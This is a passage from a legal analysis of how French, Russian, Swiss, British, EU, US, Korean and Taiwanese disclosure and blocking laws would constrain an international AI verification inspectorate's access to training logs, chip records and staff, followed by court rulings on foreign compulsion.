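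The court accepted that the circumstances in which a board approves an acquisition are economic, financial or commercial information. The answer would also have helped to build evidence, since it could have justified calling the former director as a witness in California. The lawyer had no mandate under the Hague Evidence Convention to seek it. The court rejected his arguments that he had merely approached a possible witness, that the reply was spontaneous and trivial, and that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. Seeking the information was enough for a conviction, even though he had learned almost nothing.

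An AI inspector could easily do something similar. Interviewers often put a doubtful figure to a witness to see whether the witness corrects it, and an inspector might tell an engineer in Paris that a run had reportedly lasted 90 days when the declared length was 40. Whether this would be an offence depends on whether the inspection counts as foreign "proceedings", and the form of the question would not be a defence.

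The case is weaker evidence of how often France would prosecute. It began after a witness went to the prosecutor and a company pressed the matter, and Conflict of Laws doubted that it showed a real will to apply the statute. A 2019 report to the prime minister by the deputy Raphaël Gauvain still counted only one decision applying the law in 50 years.

### Reporting a request to SISSE

Article 2 has long required anyone who receives a foreign request to inform the competent minister without delay, but until 2022 no office was clearly responsible for enforcing the law. A decree of 18 February 2022 gave that responsibility to the economy minister and made the economic-security service, SISSE, the single point of contact. Since 1 April 2022 companies have had to notify SISSE of requests from a foreign public authority, or from anyone acting on its behalf, before making the matter public.

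SISSE consults the justice and foreign ministries and any other authority concerned, then sends an opinion within one month of receiving a complete file. The company can pass the opinion to the foreign authority, and SISSE can contact that authority directly or through diplomatic channels.

Plassard describes the opinion as authorising or forbidding disclosure. Afep-Medef's *Guide à usage des entreprises d'identification des données sensibles* (2022), which two business federations wrote with SISSE, calls it non-binding. The guide's description fits the statute better, because the law gives no official the power to permit a disclosure that it forbids. A favourable opinion would still help an accused engineer, because the offence requires awareness of breaking the law. A court would struggle to find that awareness in someone the government had told that the law did not apply.

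SISSE requires companies to refer more situations to it than the phrase "foreign request" suggests. SISSE's leaflet *Comment réagir à une demande étrangère d'informations* includes cases where a foreign authority plans to audit a site in France, a company wants to send extra documents voluntarily, or a company wants to report itself abroad before any proceedings have begun. Strategic businesses must also refer applications for certification or public funding that would disclose sensitive information. So, as in China, an AI developer would have to go to the authorities before volunteering its logs to a foreign regulator.

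Some figures on the system are public:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Opinions a year | 50 to 60 |
| Change in referrals after the reform | Five times as many |
| Average time to an opinion | 17 days |
| Article 1 opinions | Nearly a month |
| Article 1 bis opinions | 5 days |
| Type of case | 42% civil, 30% criminal, 28% administrative |
| Origin of the request | 52% North America, 30% EU or UK, 7% Asia |

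The number of opinions comes from Plassard (2025), and SISSE's head gave the other figures at the Skadden round table. He also said that companies and foreign parties had complied with the law in 95% of the cases in which SISSE gave an opinion. That figure leaves out companies that never contacted SISSE, the ones most likely to have broken the law. They also risk little by staying silent, because Article 3 sets penalties for breaching Articles 1 and 1 bis but not for failing to report.

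### Empty threat or routing rule

Critics have long considered the statute an empty threat. A parliamentary mission in 2016 found that American courts had always set it aside because they saw no real risk of prosecution. French officials admitted to the mission that there had usually been little will to apply the law. An English court in 2024 and an Ontario court in 2025 also saw no real risk of prosecution, and the Ontario court ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to hand over customer data.

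The law's defenders answer that it was never meant to stop evidence from leaving France. Gauvain's report, published by Vie publique, says the law actually steers foreign requests into the normal channels of cooperation. Rouhette and colleagues would rename it the French "evidence law" because they think the word "blocking" makes foreign judges suspect delaying tactics and fits only Article 1. They also note that French criminal investigations are secret, so prosecutions since 2022 may not be public yet. SISSE's head said that his service always reports violations to prosecutors and that a lack of publicised cases did not mean there were none.

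Secrecy can explain a few years without news of a conviction, but not the decades before the reform. SISSE's record is a better argument for the statute's defenders, since hundreds of companies have filed requests with the office and would have no reason to if they thought the law had no effect. Société Générale's head of litigation told the Skadden round table that SISSE's opinions often help the bank persuade foreign authorities to use mutual legal assistance. She also said that the bank systematically refuses to give foreign regulators certain strategic documents outside those channels.

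Plassard wants heavier penalties, and calls an €18,000 fine derisory by American standards. In his report, he praises the sanctions as dissuasive and complains on the same page that they are weak. On 3 March 2026 he and 24 other deputies introduced a bill, *Proposition de loi de sécurisation de l'économie française* (Plassard, Bazin and colleagues, 2026), whose third article would rewrite the penalties.

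| Offence | Present maximum | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Individual breaches Article 1 or 1 bis | 6 months in prison and €18,000 | 5 years in prison and €1 million |
| Company breaches Article 1 or 1 bis | €90,000 | €5 million or 10% of turnover |
| Failure to report a request | None | 6 months in prison and €18,000 |

The Assembly referred the bill to its finance committee, and no later step is on record as of December 2026. The bill would leave the prohibitions unchanged. It might influence foreign courts less than its supporters hope, because the judges who set the statute aside doubted that France would prosecute at all. But the possibility of five years in prison would seriously deter an engineer thinking of helping a verifier, even if prosecution were unlikely.

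The routing argument works only if there is an approved channel for the request. An American prosecutor whom SISSE turns away can apply under the 1998 mutual legal assistance treaty between France and the United States. Société Générale's head of litigation pointed out that French companies still face contradictory obligations in areas of law that no treaty covers. No treaty covers AI verification today, so a verifier that wanted training logs would have no approved channel, and the statute could in practice block its request completely.

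### Is a verification body a "foreign public authority"?

No French court is known to have decided whether an international organisation is a "foreign public authority" under Article 1. The phrase has the same ambiguity as the Chinese *waiguo*, so it might not cover an inspectorate that France helped found. Article 111-4 of the French Penal Code requires judges to interpret criminal law strictly, which favours the narrower meaning.

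French officials may not accept that. The justice ministry's representative at the Skadden round table said the elements of the offence are assessed broadly, including who is asking. The Afep-Medef guide, which has no legal force, likewise refers to auditors and monitors who act for foreign "authorities or organisations". Christopher X cited the strict-interpretation rule in his appeal, but the Cour de cassation upheld his conviction.

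If France had joined the agreement, whether the inspectorate is foreign would matter little for disclosures the agreement provided for, because the treaty exception would cover them. If France had not joined, a prosecutor could more easily argue that the inspectorate is foreign. Another country's AI safety institute is easier to classify than under the Chinese law, because Article 1 does not require the recipient to enforce any law. A government institute that only tests models is therefore still a foreign public authority. A private evaluator is not, though collecting logs for a foreign agency could change that, as it could under the Chinese law.

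Article 1 would still apply only to information whose disclosure could harm French interests. Afep-Medef propose a test with two conditions: disclosure would do major, long-term harm to the company, and the company or its activity is strategic. One sign that a company is strategic is that it, or a company it supplies, does work on France's list of activities in which foreign investors need approval. The list covers some AI and semiconductor research.

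A log that shows only dates, chips used and power would probably not meet the first condition for most operators. The guide lists algorithms, software and parameters as examples of potentially sensitive technical data, so the source code and weights of a leading French model could meet both conditions. A customer list that showed which chips the armed forces rent might also be sensitive. As under China's export rules, counting chip-hours would be easier than repeating the run. SISSE is not bound by a company's own classification and could disagree with any of these judgments.

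### Are its inquiries "proceedings"?

Article 1 bis would cover even a harmless log if the verifier wanted it as evidence for foreign "judicial or administrative proceedings". A routine inspection does not clearly count as such a proceeding because, on a strict reading, inspectors who check a state's declaration are not hearing a case against the operator.

SISSE's leaflet supports a wider reading. It lists a foreign authority's planned audit of a French site as an example of being subject to foreign proceedings, without requiring that the authority suspect an offence. Article 1 bis also covers evidence gathered with a view to future proceedings. The leaflet is guidance on when to contact SISSE, so it errs on the side of caution, and a criminal court would not have to follow it.

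The risk grows with the possible consequences of the inspection. An inquiry into a suspected undeclared run could end in a formal finding against a named company, so it looks much more like an administrative proceeding than a yearly chip count does. If the agreement let members use the logs in their own courts or in export-control cases, the link to foreign proceedings would be clear. A rule against such use would weaken the case for applying Article 1 bis, although the verifier's own inquiry might still count as a proceeding.

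Because Article 1 bis applies to anyone, it could cover the inspectors as well as the operator. An inspector from Brazil who asked for records at a data centre near Marseille would be requesting information in France, and could face the same sentence as the engineer who supplied it. The inspector would have a better defence if the engineer sent the records unprompted, since the article does not forbid merely receiving information. Christopher X argued that he had only received information, but the judges found that he had sought it. The engineer would still commit an offence by communicating the records, whether or not anyone had asked for them.

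The treaty exception would protect both of them only for disclosures the agreement covered. If the agreement provided for the operator to send logs to the French government, which would then pass them to the inspectorate, an engineer who sent them directly to the inspectorate would not be protected. Staff interviews and whistleblower reports would need their own provisions. A political declaration would probably not count as an international agreement, so the AI safety "pact" that Britain wants for 2027 would have to be binding to protect anyone in France.

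Saffroy and Bastien suggest that sensitive information could also be shared through cooperation agreements between French and foreign authorities. They cite two that French financial regulators signed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, and imagine similar ones for export control or cybersecurity agencies. It is uncertain how far such an agreement would protect a company that relied on it if no treaty or statute backed it.

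Parliament can remove the doubt by legislating. French Business Law's *Article L821-12-4 of the French Commercial code* reproduces a provision that exempted the High Council supervising auditors from Law 68-678 for specified purposes. The provision did not mention audit firms or their staff. A French law that copied it for AI would let a ministry send logs to the verifier, but an engineer who wanted to speak directly to an inspector would still need a separate exemption.

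## Similar laws in Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States and East Asia

Few countries ban handing over data as broadly as Article 36 of China's Data Security Law does, but many that train large AI models or make chips for them restrict some of the evidence a verification body would want. Russia's restrictions depend on whether Russia belongs to the organisation requesting help, Switzerland's on whether the act is reserved for officials, and South Korea's on which technology a document describes. Penalties in the table are maximums unless otherwise stated.

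| Law | What it restricts | Would it cover an international AI inspectorate? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Criminal Code Article 284.3 | Helping to carry out decisions of organisations Russia has not joined | Yes, on the wider of two readings | 5 years in prison |
| Russia, Criminal Code Article 294.1 | Evidence-gathering in Russia by foreign or international officials | Yes, if Russia has not joined it | 5 years in prison |
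| Switzerland, Criminal Code Article 271 | Official acts on Swiss territory for a foreign state or organisation | Probably | 3 years in prison, more in serious cases |
| Switzerland, Criminal Code Article 273 | Giving trade secrets to foreign recipients | Probably | 3 years in prison, more in serious cases |
| UK, Protection of Trading Interests Act | Whatever a minister's direction forbids | Not clearly | Unlimited fine |
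| EU, GDPR Article 48 | Enforcement of foreign orders for personal data without an international agreement | No, but other GDPR transfer rules would | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| EU, Data Act Article 32 | Foreign official access to non-personal data held by cloud providers | Partly | Set by each member state |
| US, Stored Communications Act | Disclosure of message contents by service providers | Yes | Civil damages |
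| US, bulk data rule | Access to Americans' sensitive data from six countries | Only through staff linked to those countries | 20 years in prison and $1 million |
| US, Export Administration Regulations | Release of controlled technology to foreign nationals | Yes | 20 years in prison and $1 million |
| South Korea, Industrial Technology Act | Sending national core technology abroad | Yes | At least 3 years in prison |
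| Taiwan, National Security Act | Passing on trade secrets in core technologies | Unclear | 12 years in prison |

### Helping an organisation Russia has not joined

Article 284.3 of the Russian Criminal Code arose from Russia's dispute with the International Criminal Court, which issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and his children's rights commissioner on 17 March 2023. According to *Criminal Liability for Assisting in the Execution of Decisions of International Organizations* (Skoblikov, 2024), about 300 deputies added the article to a government bill on sabotage, and it first appeared in the public record the day before the Duma passed the bill in its final readings.

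Hasty drafting left the article's wording ambiguous. It makes it a crime to help carry out decisions of international organisations that Russia has not joined, or of foreign state bodies, "on the criminal prosecution" of Russian officials and soldiers. The words about prosecution may limit both kinds of decision or only the second. If they limit only the second, it is a crime to help carry out any decision of an international organisation that Russia has not joined.

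Skoblikov, a criminal lawyer at the Russian Academy of Sciences, argues for the narrower reading. He says the wider one would make it a crime for a Russian in Paris to help carry out a European Court of Human Rights judgment against France. He says it would also punish people for carrying out the awards of foreign arbitration bodies, which Russian exporters routinely name in their contracts. These are good arguments, but no Russian court has to accept them, and he expected no official interpretation soon. The penalties include prison, a fine of up to 1 million roubles and a ban on certain jobs, according to TASS's *New law sets penalty for complying with illegal decisions of international organizations*.

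Some of Skoblikov's colleagues objected that they knew of no cases under the article, and he replied that criminal statistics lag well behind new offences. The closest prosecution on record was brought under other articles. Mediazona's *15 years for a warrant* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Moscow City Court sentenced eight judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in absentia to terms of up to 15 years for their part in the warrant for Putin.

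Suppose Russia stays out of an AI agreement and the agreement's inspectorate decides that a data centre near Moscow must produce its training logs. An engineer who sends them commits an offence on the wider reading of the law, but not on the narrower one, because nobody has decided to prosecute a Russian official. A letter that only asks for help might not count as a "decision" on either reading. Russian criminal law also applies to citizens abroad, so a Russian engineer at a data centre in Malaysia would face the same uncertainty.

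Article 284.3 applies only where no more serious offence does. One more serious offence, Article 275.1, threatens whistleblowers more directly. It punishes confidential cooperation with a foreign state or with an international or foreign organisation, if the person intends to help activity that they know is directed against Russia's security. The sentence is three to eight years, and the article makes no exception for organisations that Russia has joined. A whistleblower programme has to promise confidentiality to attract anyone, but confidentiality is one element of the Article 275.1 offence.

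A newer article, 294.1, is aimed at the inspectors themselves. It took effect on 1 September 2025, according to a Russian district prosecutor's notice. *The First “Blocking” Statute Against Unlawful Foreign Law Enforcement and Judicial Activities* (Litvishko, 2026) gives the text in English. The article punishes an official of a foreign state, or of an international body that Russia has not joined, who carries out in Russia what Russian law regards as an investigative or procedural act. The act must bypass the official procedure and have a purpose contrary to Russia's interests. A video call to a person in Russia counts as acting in Russia, so the official need not enter the country.

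Litvishko is a senior official in the Russian Prosecutor General's Office, which drafted the bill, so his account is a good guide to how prosecutors understand the article. He cites an earlier example of the problem, the British inquiry into the killing of Alexander Litvinenko. The inquiry's staff contacted possible witnesses in Russia directly, and at the time Moscow could only protest.

He reads the article as covering the gathering of proof in both administrative and criminal proceedings, but not purely administrative measures, which might include a routine chip count. An inspector in Geneva who questioned a Moscow engineer by video about an undeclared run would come much closer to the offence than one who asked for a list of serial numbers.

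According to Litvishko, Russian prosecutors have drafted a law that would go further, forbidding Russian service providers to answer data requests that come directly from abroad, with administrative penalties for those that do. If it passed in that form, a Russian cloud company could not send its customers' usage records to a verifier that requested them this way, whatever the verifier's purpose.

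### Acting for a foreign power in Switzerland

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code forbids anyone to carry out on Swiss territory, without authority, acts for a foreign state that are the responsibility of a public official. The English text in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) also covers acts for "a foreign party or organisation" and anyone who facilitates them. Mondaq's *New precedent does not provide clear guidance* traces the offence to a 1935 anti-spying law, passed after German agents kidnapped the journalist Berthold Jacob from Basel. The offence later became an obstacle to ordinary foreign investigations, because collecting evidence is an official's job in Switzerland.

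In the leading case, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *148 IV 66* (2021), the chairman of a Zurich asset management company discovered that some clients might have evaded American tax and reported his company to the US Department of Justice in October 2012. The department declined to ask for the client files through official channels. In November 2013, hoping for a non-prosecution agreement, he flew to the United States with a USB stick, and a lawyer gave the department 109 files on his behalf.

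Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court acquitted the defendant in May 2018 because a university professor and a law firm had told him that the handover was lawful. The Federal Supreme Court overturned the acquittal in December 2018, holding that he could have avoided his mistake about the law. CDBF's *Transfer of client data to the United States*, a Swiss banking law commentary, considers that view rather harsh. The lower court then convicted him and fined him 10,000 francs, and the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 1 November 2021.

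In the 2021 judgment, the court explained that people may give a foreign authority only material they can freely dispose of. This excludes non-public information that identifies third parties, which may leave the country only through mutual assistance. Copies of some files also existed in the Cayman Islands and Liechtenstein, but this made no difference because the defendant had carried the files out of Switzerland. The court left open whether sending them from one of those places would have been lawful.

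Whether a Swiss company could lawfully give a log to an AI verifier would depend largely on whose information the log contains. A developer that owns its cluster discloses its own information when it reports the dates, chips and power of its runs, but a cloud provider that reports which customer rented 4,000 chips for six weeks discloses a third party's. The provider might safely report total chip-hours, but a verifier could not tell from the total who had trained what.

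An inspector who questions engineers in a Zurich data centre appears to be performing an official act, whoever the questions concern, and the local manager who arranges the interviews may be facilitating it. Article 271 punishes only acts done without authority, so a permit from the responsible federal department would solve the problem. In July 2013 the Swiss government published a model permit that allowed banks to cooperate with the US Department of Justice within set limits. A similar model permit could cover every data centre at once without a treaty.

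Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code, on industrial espionage, forbids making a manufacturing or trade secret available to a foreign official agency, a foreign organisation or a private enterprise (Lawbrary, *Swiss Criminal Code*). This list of recipients is wider than those in the Chinese and French handover bans, and it covers a private evaluator in California. In a case described in CMS's *Selling Swiss bank customers confidential data*, Switzerland's highest court applied the article to the sale of bank data and accepted that it can reach acts committed abroad, provided the information has a sufficient link to Switzerland.

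Swiss lawyers generally accept that a company may reveal its own secrets if doing so harms no third party or national interest. The article therefore mainly affects engineers who act without their employer's consent. A count of chips may not be a trade secret, but a customer list or a record of training methods very probably is.

Switzerland has begun to relax these rules for foreign civil cases. Since 1 January 2026 a party may voluntarily produce evidence in such a case without breaching Article 271 if it meets the statutory conditions, according to Oberson Abels' *Legal Update January 2026* (2026). Trade-secret protection still applies. EAPIL's *Switzerland simplifies taking of evidence by conference call or videoconference* (2026) reports that people in Switzerland may now join civil hearings abroad by video even if the foreign state is outside the Hague Evidence Convention. Witnesses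 may speak their mother tongue, and the connection must protect personal data. Neither change covers an inspection, which is not a civil case.

### Bans by ministerial order in Britain

Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 forbids nothing until a minister acts, much like China's Decree 835. Under section 1, the minister can forbid compliance with another country's trade measures that reach beyond its territory and damage British trading interests. Under section 2, the minister can direct a person in the UK not to comply when a foreign court, tribunal or authority demands commercial information, or commercial documents held outside that country's territory.

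The minister has to find that the demand is inadmissible, and the Act makes this easy in a case like AI verification. A demand is inadmissible if it infringes British sovereignty, or if compliance would harm national security or relations with another government. It is also inadmissible if it serves any purpose other than civil or criminal proceedings already under way in the foreign country, or if it does not specify particular documents. A routine request for six months of training logs would be inadmissible because it is not made for such proceedings, and possibly also because it is not specific enough.

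Ministers have rarely used the Act. The best-known directions came in June 1983, after the low-cost airline Laker Airways had collapsed and its liquidator had brought a competition suit in Washington against British Airways, British Caledonian and others, alleging that they had conspired to destroy it. The government forbade the British airlines to supply documents or information held in Britain for the case. The airlines argued that they could no longer defend themselves and asked the English courts to stop the suit. In 1984 the House of Lords held that the directions were lawful but refused to stop the suit, so the two companies faced a trial in which they could not use their records held in Britain.

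Knowingly breaking a direction can bring an unlimited fine but not prison, and only the minister, or someone with the Attorney General's consent, can prosecute. An engineer in Manchester who sends a training log to a foreign inspector today commits no offence under the Act, because no direction forbids it. Her contract or other laws, such as official secrets legislation, may still forbid it.

Section 2 fits an international inspectorate poorly because it refers to a court, tribunal or authority "of an overseas country". The Chinese word *waiguo* raises the same difficulty. A minister who wanted to block an inspectorate could more safely target the national laws that member states used to enforce its demands. A British government that had signed the agreement would have little reason to block the inspectorate.

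### Disclosure only under an international agreement in the European Union

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, an order from a non-EU court or administrative authority requiring a company to hand over personal data can be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article does not affect the other grounds on which the regulation permits transfers abroad.

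That last clause makes Article 48 less strict than it first appears. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted final guidelines on the article in June 2025. Under their two-step test, a company that receives a foreign request needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for sending it outside the EU. An international agreement can supply both if it contains suitable safeguards. Without such an agreement, the company may still look for another basis and ground, though the board reads the regulation's exceptions for particular situations narrowly.

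The final guidelines also cover requests that arrive through a parent company. If an American parent receives an order and asks its Irish subsidiary for the data, the subsidiary's transfer to the parent must pass the same two-step test. An AI verifier therefore could not avoid the test by sending its request to a developer's headquarters in California.

Article 48 mentions only authorities of a "third country", meaning a state outside the EU, which an international inspectorate is not. The regulation's general rules on transfers do cover international organisations, defined as bodies governed by public international law or set up under an agreement between countries. Transfers to the inspectorate would therefore need one of the ordinary grounds. In July 2025 the European Commission decided for the first time that an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation, protects personal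 data well enough to receive it freely. An AI inspectorate could seek the same status, but only once its privacy rules were in place.

Fines for unlawful transfers can be large. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could remotely view European users' data without adequate protection. The decision was not based on Article 48, but some proposals would have inspectors read inference logs by remote viewing too. Training logs rarely contain personal data beyond staff names, which an operator can remove.

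Article 32 of the Data Act applies the idea to non-personal data, and it has been in application since 12 September 2025. It binds providers of data processing services, chiefly cloud companies, for data they hold in the EU. They must take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent access by foreign governments that would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign decision ordering them to hand over such data is enforceable only under an international agreement. If there is none, the provider may comply only when the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

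1. it requires the decision to give reasons, to be proportionate and to be specific, for example by linking the demand to particular suspects or infringements;
2. a court there can review the provider's objection;
3. that court can take account of interests that EU or national law protects.

The provider can ask a national authority for an opinion, for instance if it thinks the demand involves trade secrets or other commercially sensitive data. It must ask for one if it thinks the demand may affect the national security or defence interests of the EU or a member state. It may refuse the demand if no answer comes within a month or if the authority finds the conditions unmet. Otherwise it must hand over only the minimum data permitted and normally tell the customer first.

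If a foreign AI agency ordered a cloud company in Frankfurt to produce the logs of every large training run on its machines, the order would probably fail the first condition, because a routine check concerns no suspect or particular infringement. An order about a single run would have a better chance if satellite images or power records had made that run suspicious. The conditions therefore favour investigations over the regular accounting of chip-hours that several verification proposals depend on.

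It is again less clear whether the law covers an inspectorate. The duty to prevent access applies to "international and third-country governmental access", which could include access by an intergovernmental body, but the rules on orders mention only third countries. Article 32 does not bind the cloud company's customer, so it does not stop a developer that rents the Frankfurt machines from downloading its own logs and sending them to anyone.

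### American limits on contents, bulk data and technology

The United States has no general ban on handing evidence to foreign bodies, and its courts regularly order foreign companies to produce evidence even when another country's ban forbids it. But several American laws work much like a ban for particular kinds of evidence.

The oldest is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that provide communications or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications unless an exception applies. The exceptions include American warrants and the customer's consent. A foreign government's own court order doesn't qualify unless it is made under an executive agreement approved under the CLOUD Act of 2018. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force, and other governments ordinarily need mutual legal assistance.

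The US Stored Communications Act can block disclosure even when the evidence is sought for a case before an international court. The Gambia had sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention, and in 2020 it asked a court in Washington to order Facebook to hand over material from Myanmar officials' accounts that the company had taken down. A magistrate judge agreed in September 2021, but that December a district judge set aside the part of the order covering private communications, because the Act protected them even after Facebook had removed them.

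This law would affect an AI verifier mainly when it seeks data from cloud companies. Files that a developer stores on rented servers, including its training logs, probably count as "contents" under the Act. The cloud company may not disclose contents without the developer's consent, but it may give records about a customer, such as who rented how many chips and for how long, to anyone except an American government body, which needs legal process. A willing company could therefore give a foreign inspectorate billing records that the US Commerce Department would need a legal order to obtain.

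The law is less settled on whether a user's conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication when the company running the chatbot is a party to it. A careful developer would treat inference logs as protected until a court decides.

American restrictions on sending data to particular countries are newer. *Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking* (Sacks, Luo and Webster, 2024) explains that officials could previously act on such transfers only case by case, when they reviewed a foreign investment or a telecoms licence. In February 2024 President Biden ordered the Justice Department to write general rules. The final rule took effect in April 2025 and covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as people and companies linked to them.

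The rule restricts commercial dealings that would give those recipients access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk, such as health data on more than 10,000 people or the precise location of more than 1,000 devices. It bans some dealings, such as selling them data, and allows others, such as hiring them as contractors, under security requirements. The country list has influenced other agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, which in April 2025 closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in the six countries.

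Chip registries fall outside the location category, even though a large American data centre contains far more than 1,000 devices, because the rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual. Inference logs are more likely to be covered because they can contain health data. Even then, giving logs to an inspectorate would usually not be a commercial dealing. A Chinese scientist living in Geneva and working for the inspectorate would not normally be a covered person, but an official on loan from the Chinese government would be.

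The rule also exempts transfers required or authorised by federal law or by an international agreement to which the United States is a party. An AI agreement that let inspectors see usage logs would fit that exemption, but a joint summit statement would be a weak basis for claiming it.

Export controls are the American rules most likely to hinder an on-site inspection. The Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Letting the person look at equipment counts as a release if it reveals the technology, and so does discussing the technology. Separate regulations apply a similar rule to military technology. In 2009 a federal court sentenced John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate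 student access to technical data from an Air Force drone project.

Walking through a hall in Virginia and counting racks should not be a release of technology under American export regulations, because the outside of a server reveals little about how it was made. As with the chip designs that China has proposed to control, the difficulty begins when an inspector needs circuit designs or firmware to check a chip's security features. The company would probably need a licence to share these with a Chinese inspector, and American policy is to keep this technology from China. The regulations have a licence exception for the official work of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, but not for AI inspectors.

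### Chip technology in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan make most of the advanced memory and processors in AI systems, and both protect particular technologies regardless of who requests them. South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology lets the government designate national core technologies. These include the design and manufacture of DRAM at 30 nanometres and below, and the DRAM-stacking technology used to make high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. A company needs the industry minister's approval to export a core technology that it developed with state funding, and must report exports of other core technologies in advance.

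Parliament made the law much stricter with amendments that took effect in July 2025. The maximum fine for leaking a core technology abroad rose from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (about $4.7 million), on top of a prison sentence of at least three years. Prosecutors previously had to prove that the offender intended the technology to be used abroad, but now they need only prove that the offender knew it would be. An engineer who sent process files to a foreign inspectorate purely to expose a breach might have argued under the old text that she did not intend foreign use, but that argument would now be weaker.

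Korean courts impose long sentences. In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court, at first instance, sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing DRAM technology to the Chinese chipmaker CXMT. The case concerned commercial theft, and a judge might treat disclosure to a treaty body more leniently, but the minimum sentence would limit any leniency.

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to create a similar offence of stealing or disclosing trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force, or for organisations they control. The fine can reach NT$100 million (about $3 million). Using such secrets outside Taiwan without permission is a related offence, punishable by three to ten years in prison. In December 2023 the government listed 22 of these technologies, including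 chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below, and it has since added more.

In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors brought the first case over these core technologies, charging three people with taking secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with equipment. The law therefore matters even when nobody in China is involved. An international inspectorate is not clearly one of the listed recipients, but taking protected files to its headquarters might count as use abroad.

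Neither country's rules would normally cover a training log or a record of which customer bought how many finished chips, because such records describe products and the two laws protect the knowledge of how to make them. Estimating a factory's output would be harder, because a verifier would need to know the yield, which is the share of chips that work. If a foundry processes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 large AI chips, it makes 360,000 working chips at a 60% yield and 480,000 at 80%. Chipmakers guard their yields closely because they show how well a company has mastered a process, and officials could plausibly treat yield data as part of the protected technology.

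The chipmakers' response to a US data request in 2021 suggests how they would behave. During a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked them to volunteer data on their stocks, orders and customers. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all answered by the November deadline but withheld sensitive details, and TSMC stressed that it had disclosed nothing about individual customers. Customer confidentiality seems to have mattered at least as much as the technology laws, and it is the more serious obstacle for a chip registry, which is meant to show who holds the chips.

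Taiwan probably could not join an AI agreement, because it is outside the United Nations and most treaty organisations. Inspectors who wanted production records from its foundries would therefore need a separate arrangement with the Taiwanese authorities, whereas South Korea could join and adjust its approval procedure to match.

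## Whether one country's ban excuses refusal in another

A company that obeys one of these bans may be defying a court in another country that has asked for its records. The company can ask that court to excuse it because another state's law forbade it to comply, an argument called the foreign compulsion defence. American and English judges have heard this argument for decades, and they usually order the company to produce the records anyway.

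Their main reason is that a court's own rules govern how it collects evidence. If foreign law could override those rules, a company could put its files out of reach by storing them in a country with a suitable statute. The EU makes this objection to Nuctech's position on its emails. Judges still give foreign law some weight out of comity, which is respect for another state's laws and interests when they conflict with those of the court's own state. They disagree about how much weight to give it.

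### The Aérospatiale ruling

The leading American decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale et al. v. United States District Court* (1987). In August 1980 a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa, injuring the pilot and a passenger, who sued the two manufacturers, both owned by the French state. The companies answered the plaintiffs' early requests for material in the United States but objected to later requests for evidence in France. They argued that the Hague Evidence Convention was the only lawful way to get that evidence and that the French blocking statute prohibited them from providing it any other way.

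All nine justices rejected the claim that the convention was the only way to obtain the evidence. By five votes to four, the court also refused to make litigants try it before using American procedure, because letters of request were often slow, expensive and less certain to produce the evidence. The majority also thought such a requirement would be unfair, because a French manufacturer that had chosen to sell in the United States would face lighter demands for documents than its American competitors.

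The majority dealt with the French statute in a footnote. It said that such laws do not take away an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence, even if producing it breaks them. Read literally, the statute would forbid American judges to order any evidence from a French party, and the justices found it especially odd to grant that privilege to companies owned by the state that had passed the law. They thought the statute was relevant only so far as its terms and enforcement showed France's interest in withholding specific kinds of material, so a ban that nobody enforces counts for little.

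Instead of a fixed rule, the majority told judges to examine each case, and pointed to five factors:

1. how important the information is to the case;
2. how specific the request is;
3. whether the information originated in the United States;
4. whether there is another way to get it;
5. whether refusal would undermine important American interests, or compliance would undermine those of the state where the information is.

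Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, would have presumed that courts should use the convention first in most cases. He expected judges to weigh the competing interests badly and fall back on their own procedure. Three decades later, *The French Blocking Statute and Cross-Border Discovery* (Barda and Rouhette, 2020) reported that American courts gave the French statute little deference, much as he had expected. It also found that French companies often broke the statute for business reasons, because losing access to the American market would hurt them more than breaking a law under which France did not prosecute them.

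### Three Chinese banks

The most thorough application of these factors to Chinese law came in 2019. Three partly state-owned banks in China held records of a company that American investigators believed was a front for a North Korean state firm. The company had allegedly helped North Korea export hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of coal and other minerals, earning dollars that could pay for its nuclear weapons programme. In December 2017 the US government subpoenaed records from 2012 to 2017.

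The banks replied that Chinese law allowed them to release the records only through the mutual legal assistance agreement of 2000. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered the five factors from *Aérospatiale* and two more, hardship and good faith, and ordered the banks to comply. When they refused, it held them in contempt in April 2019 and set fines of $50,000 a day for each bank. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the contempt orders that July in *In re Sealed Case*, in an opinion by Judge Tatel.

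| Factor | Finding | Favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | The records were the foundation of the investigation | US government |
| Specificity | Named accounts, a fixed period and a defined set of records | US government |
| Origin | The records came from outside the United States | Banks |
| Alternative | The treaty route would probably fail | US government |
| National interests | Stopping a nuclear programme outweighed banking secrecy | US government |
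| Hardship | Chinese penalties were rare, modest and speculative | US government |
| Good faith | The government agreed that the banks had acted in good faith | Banks |

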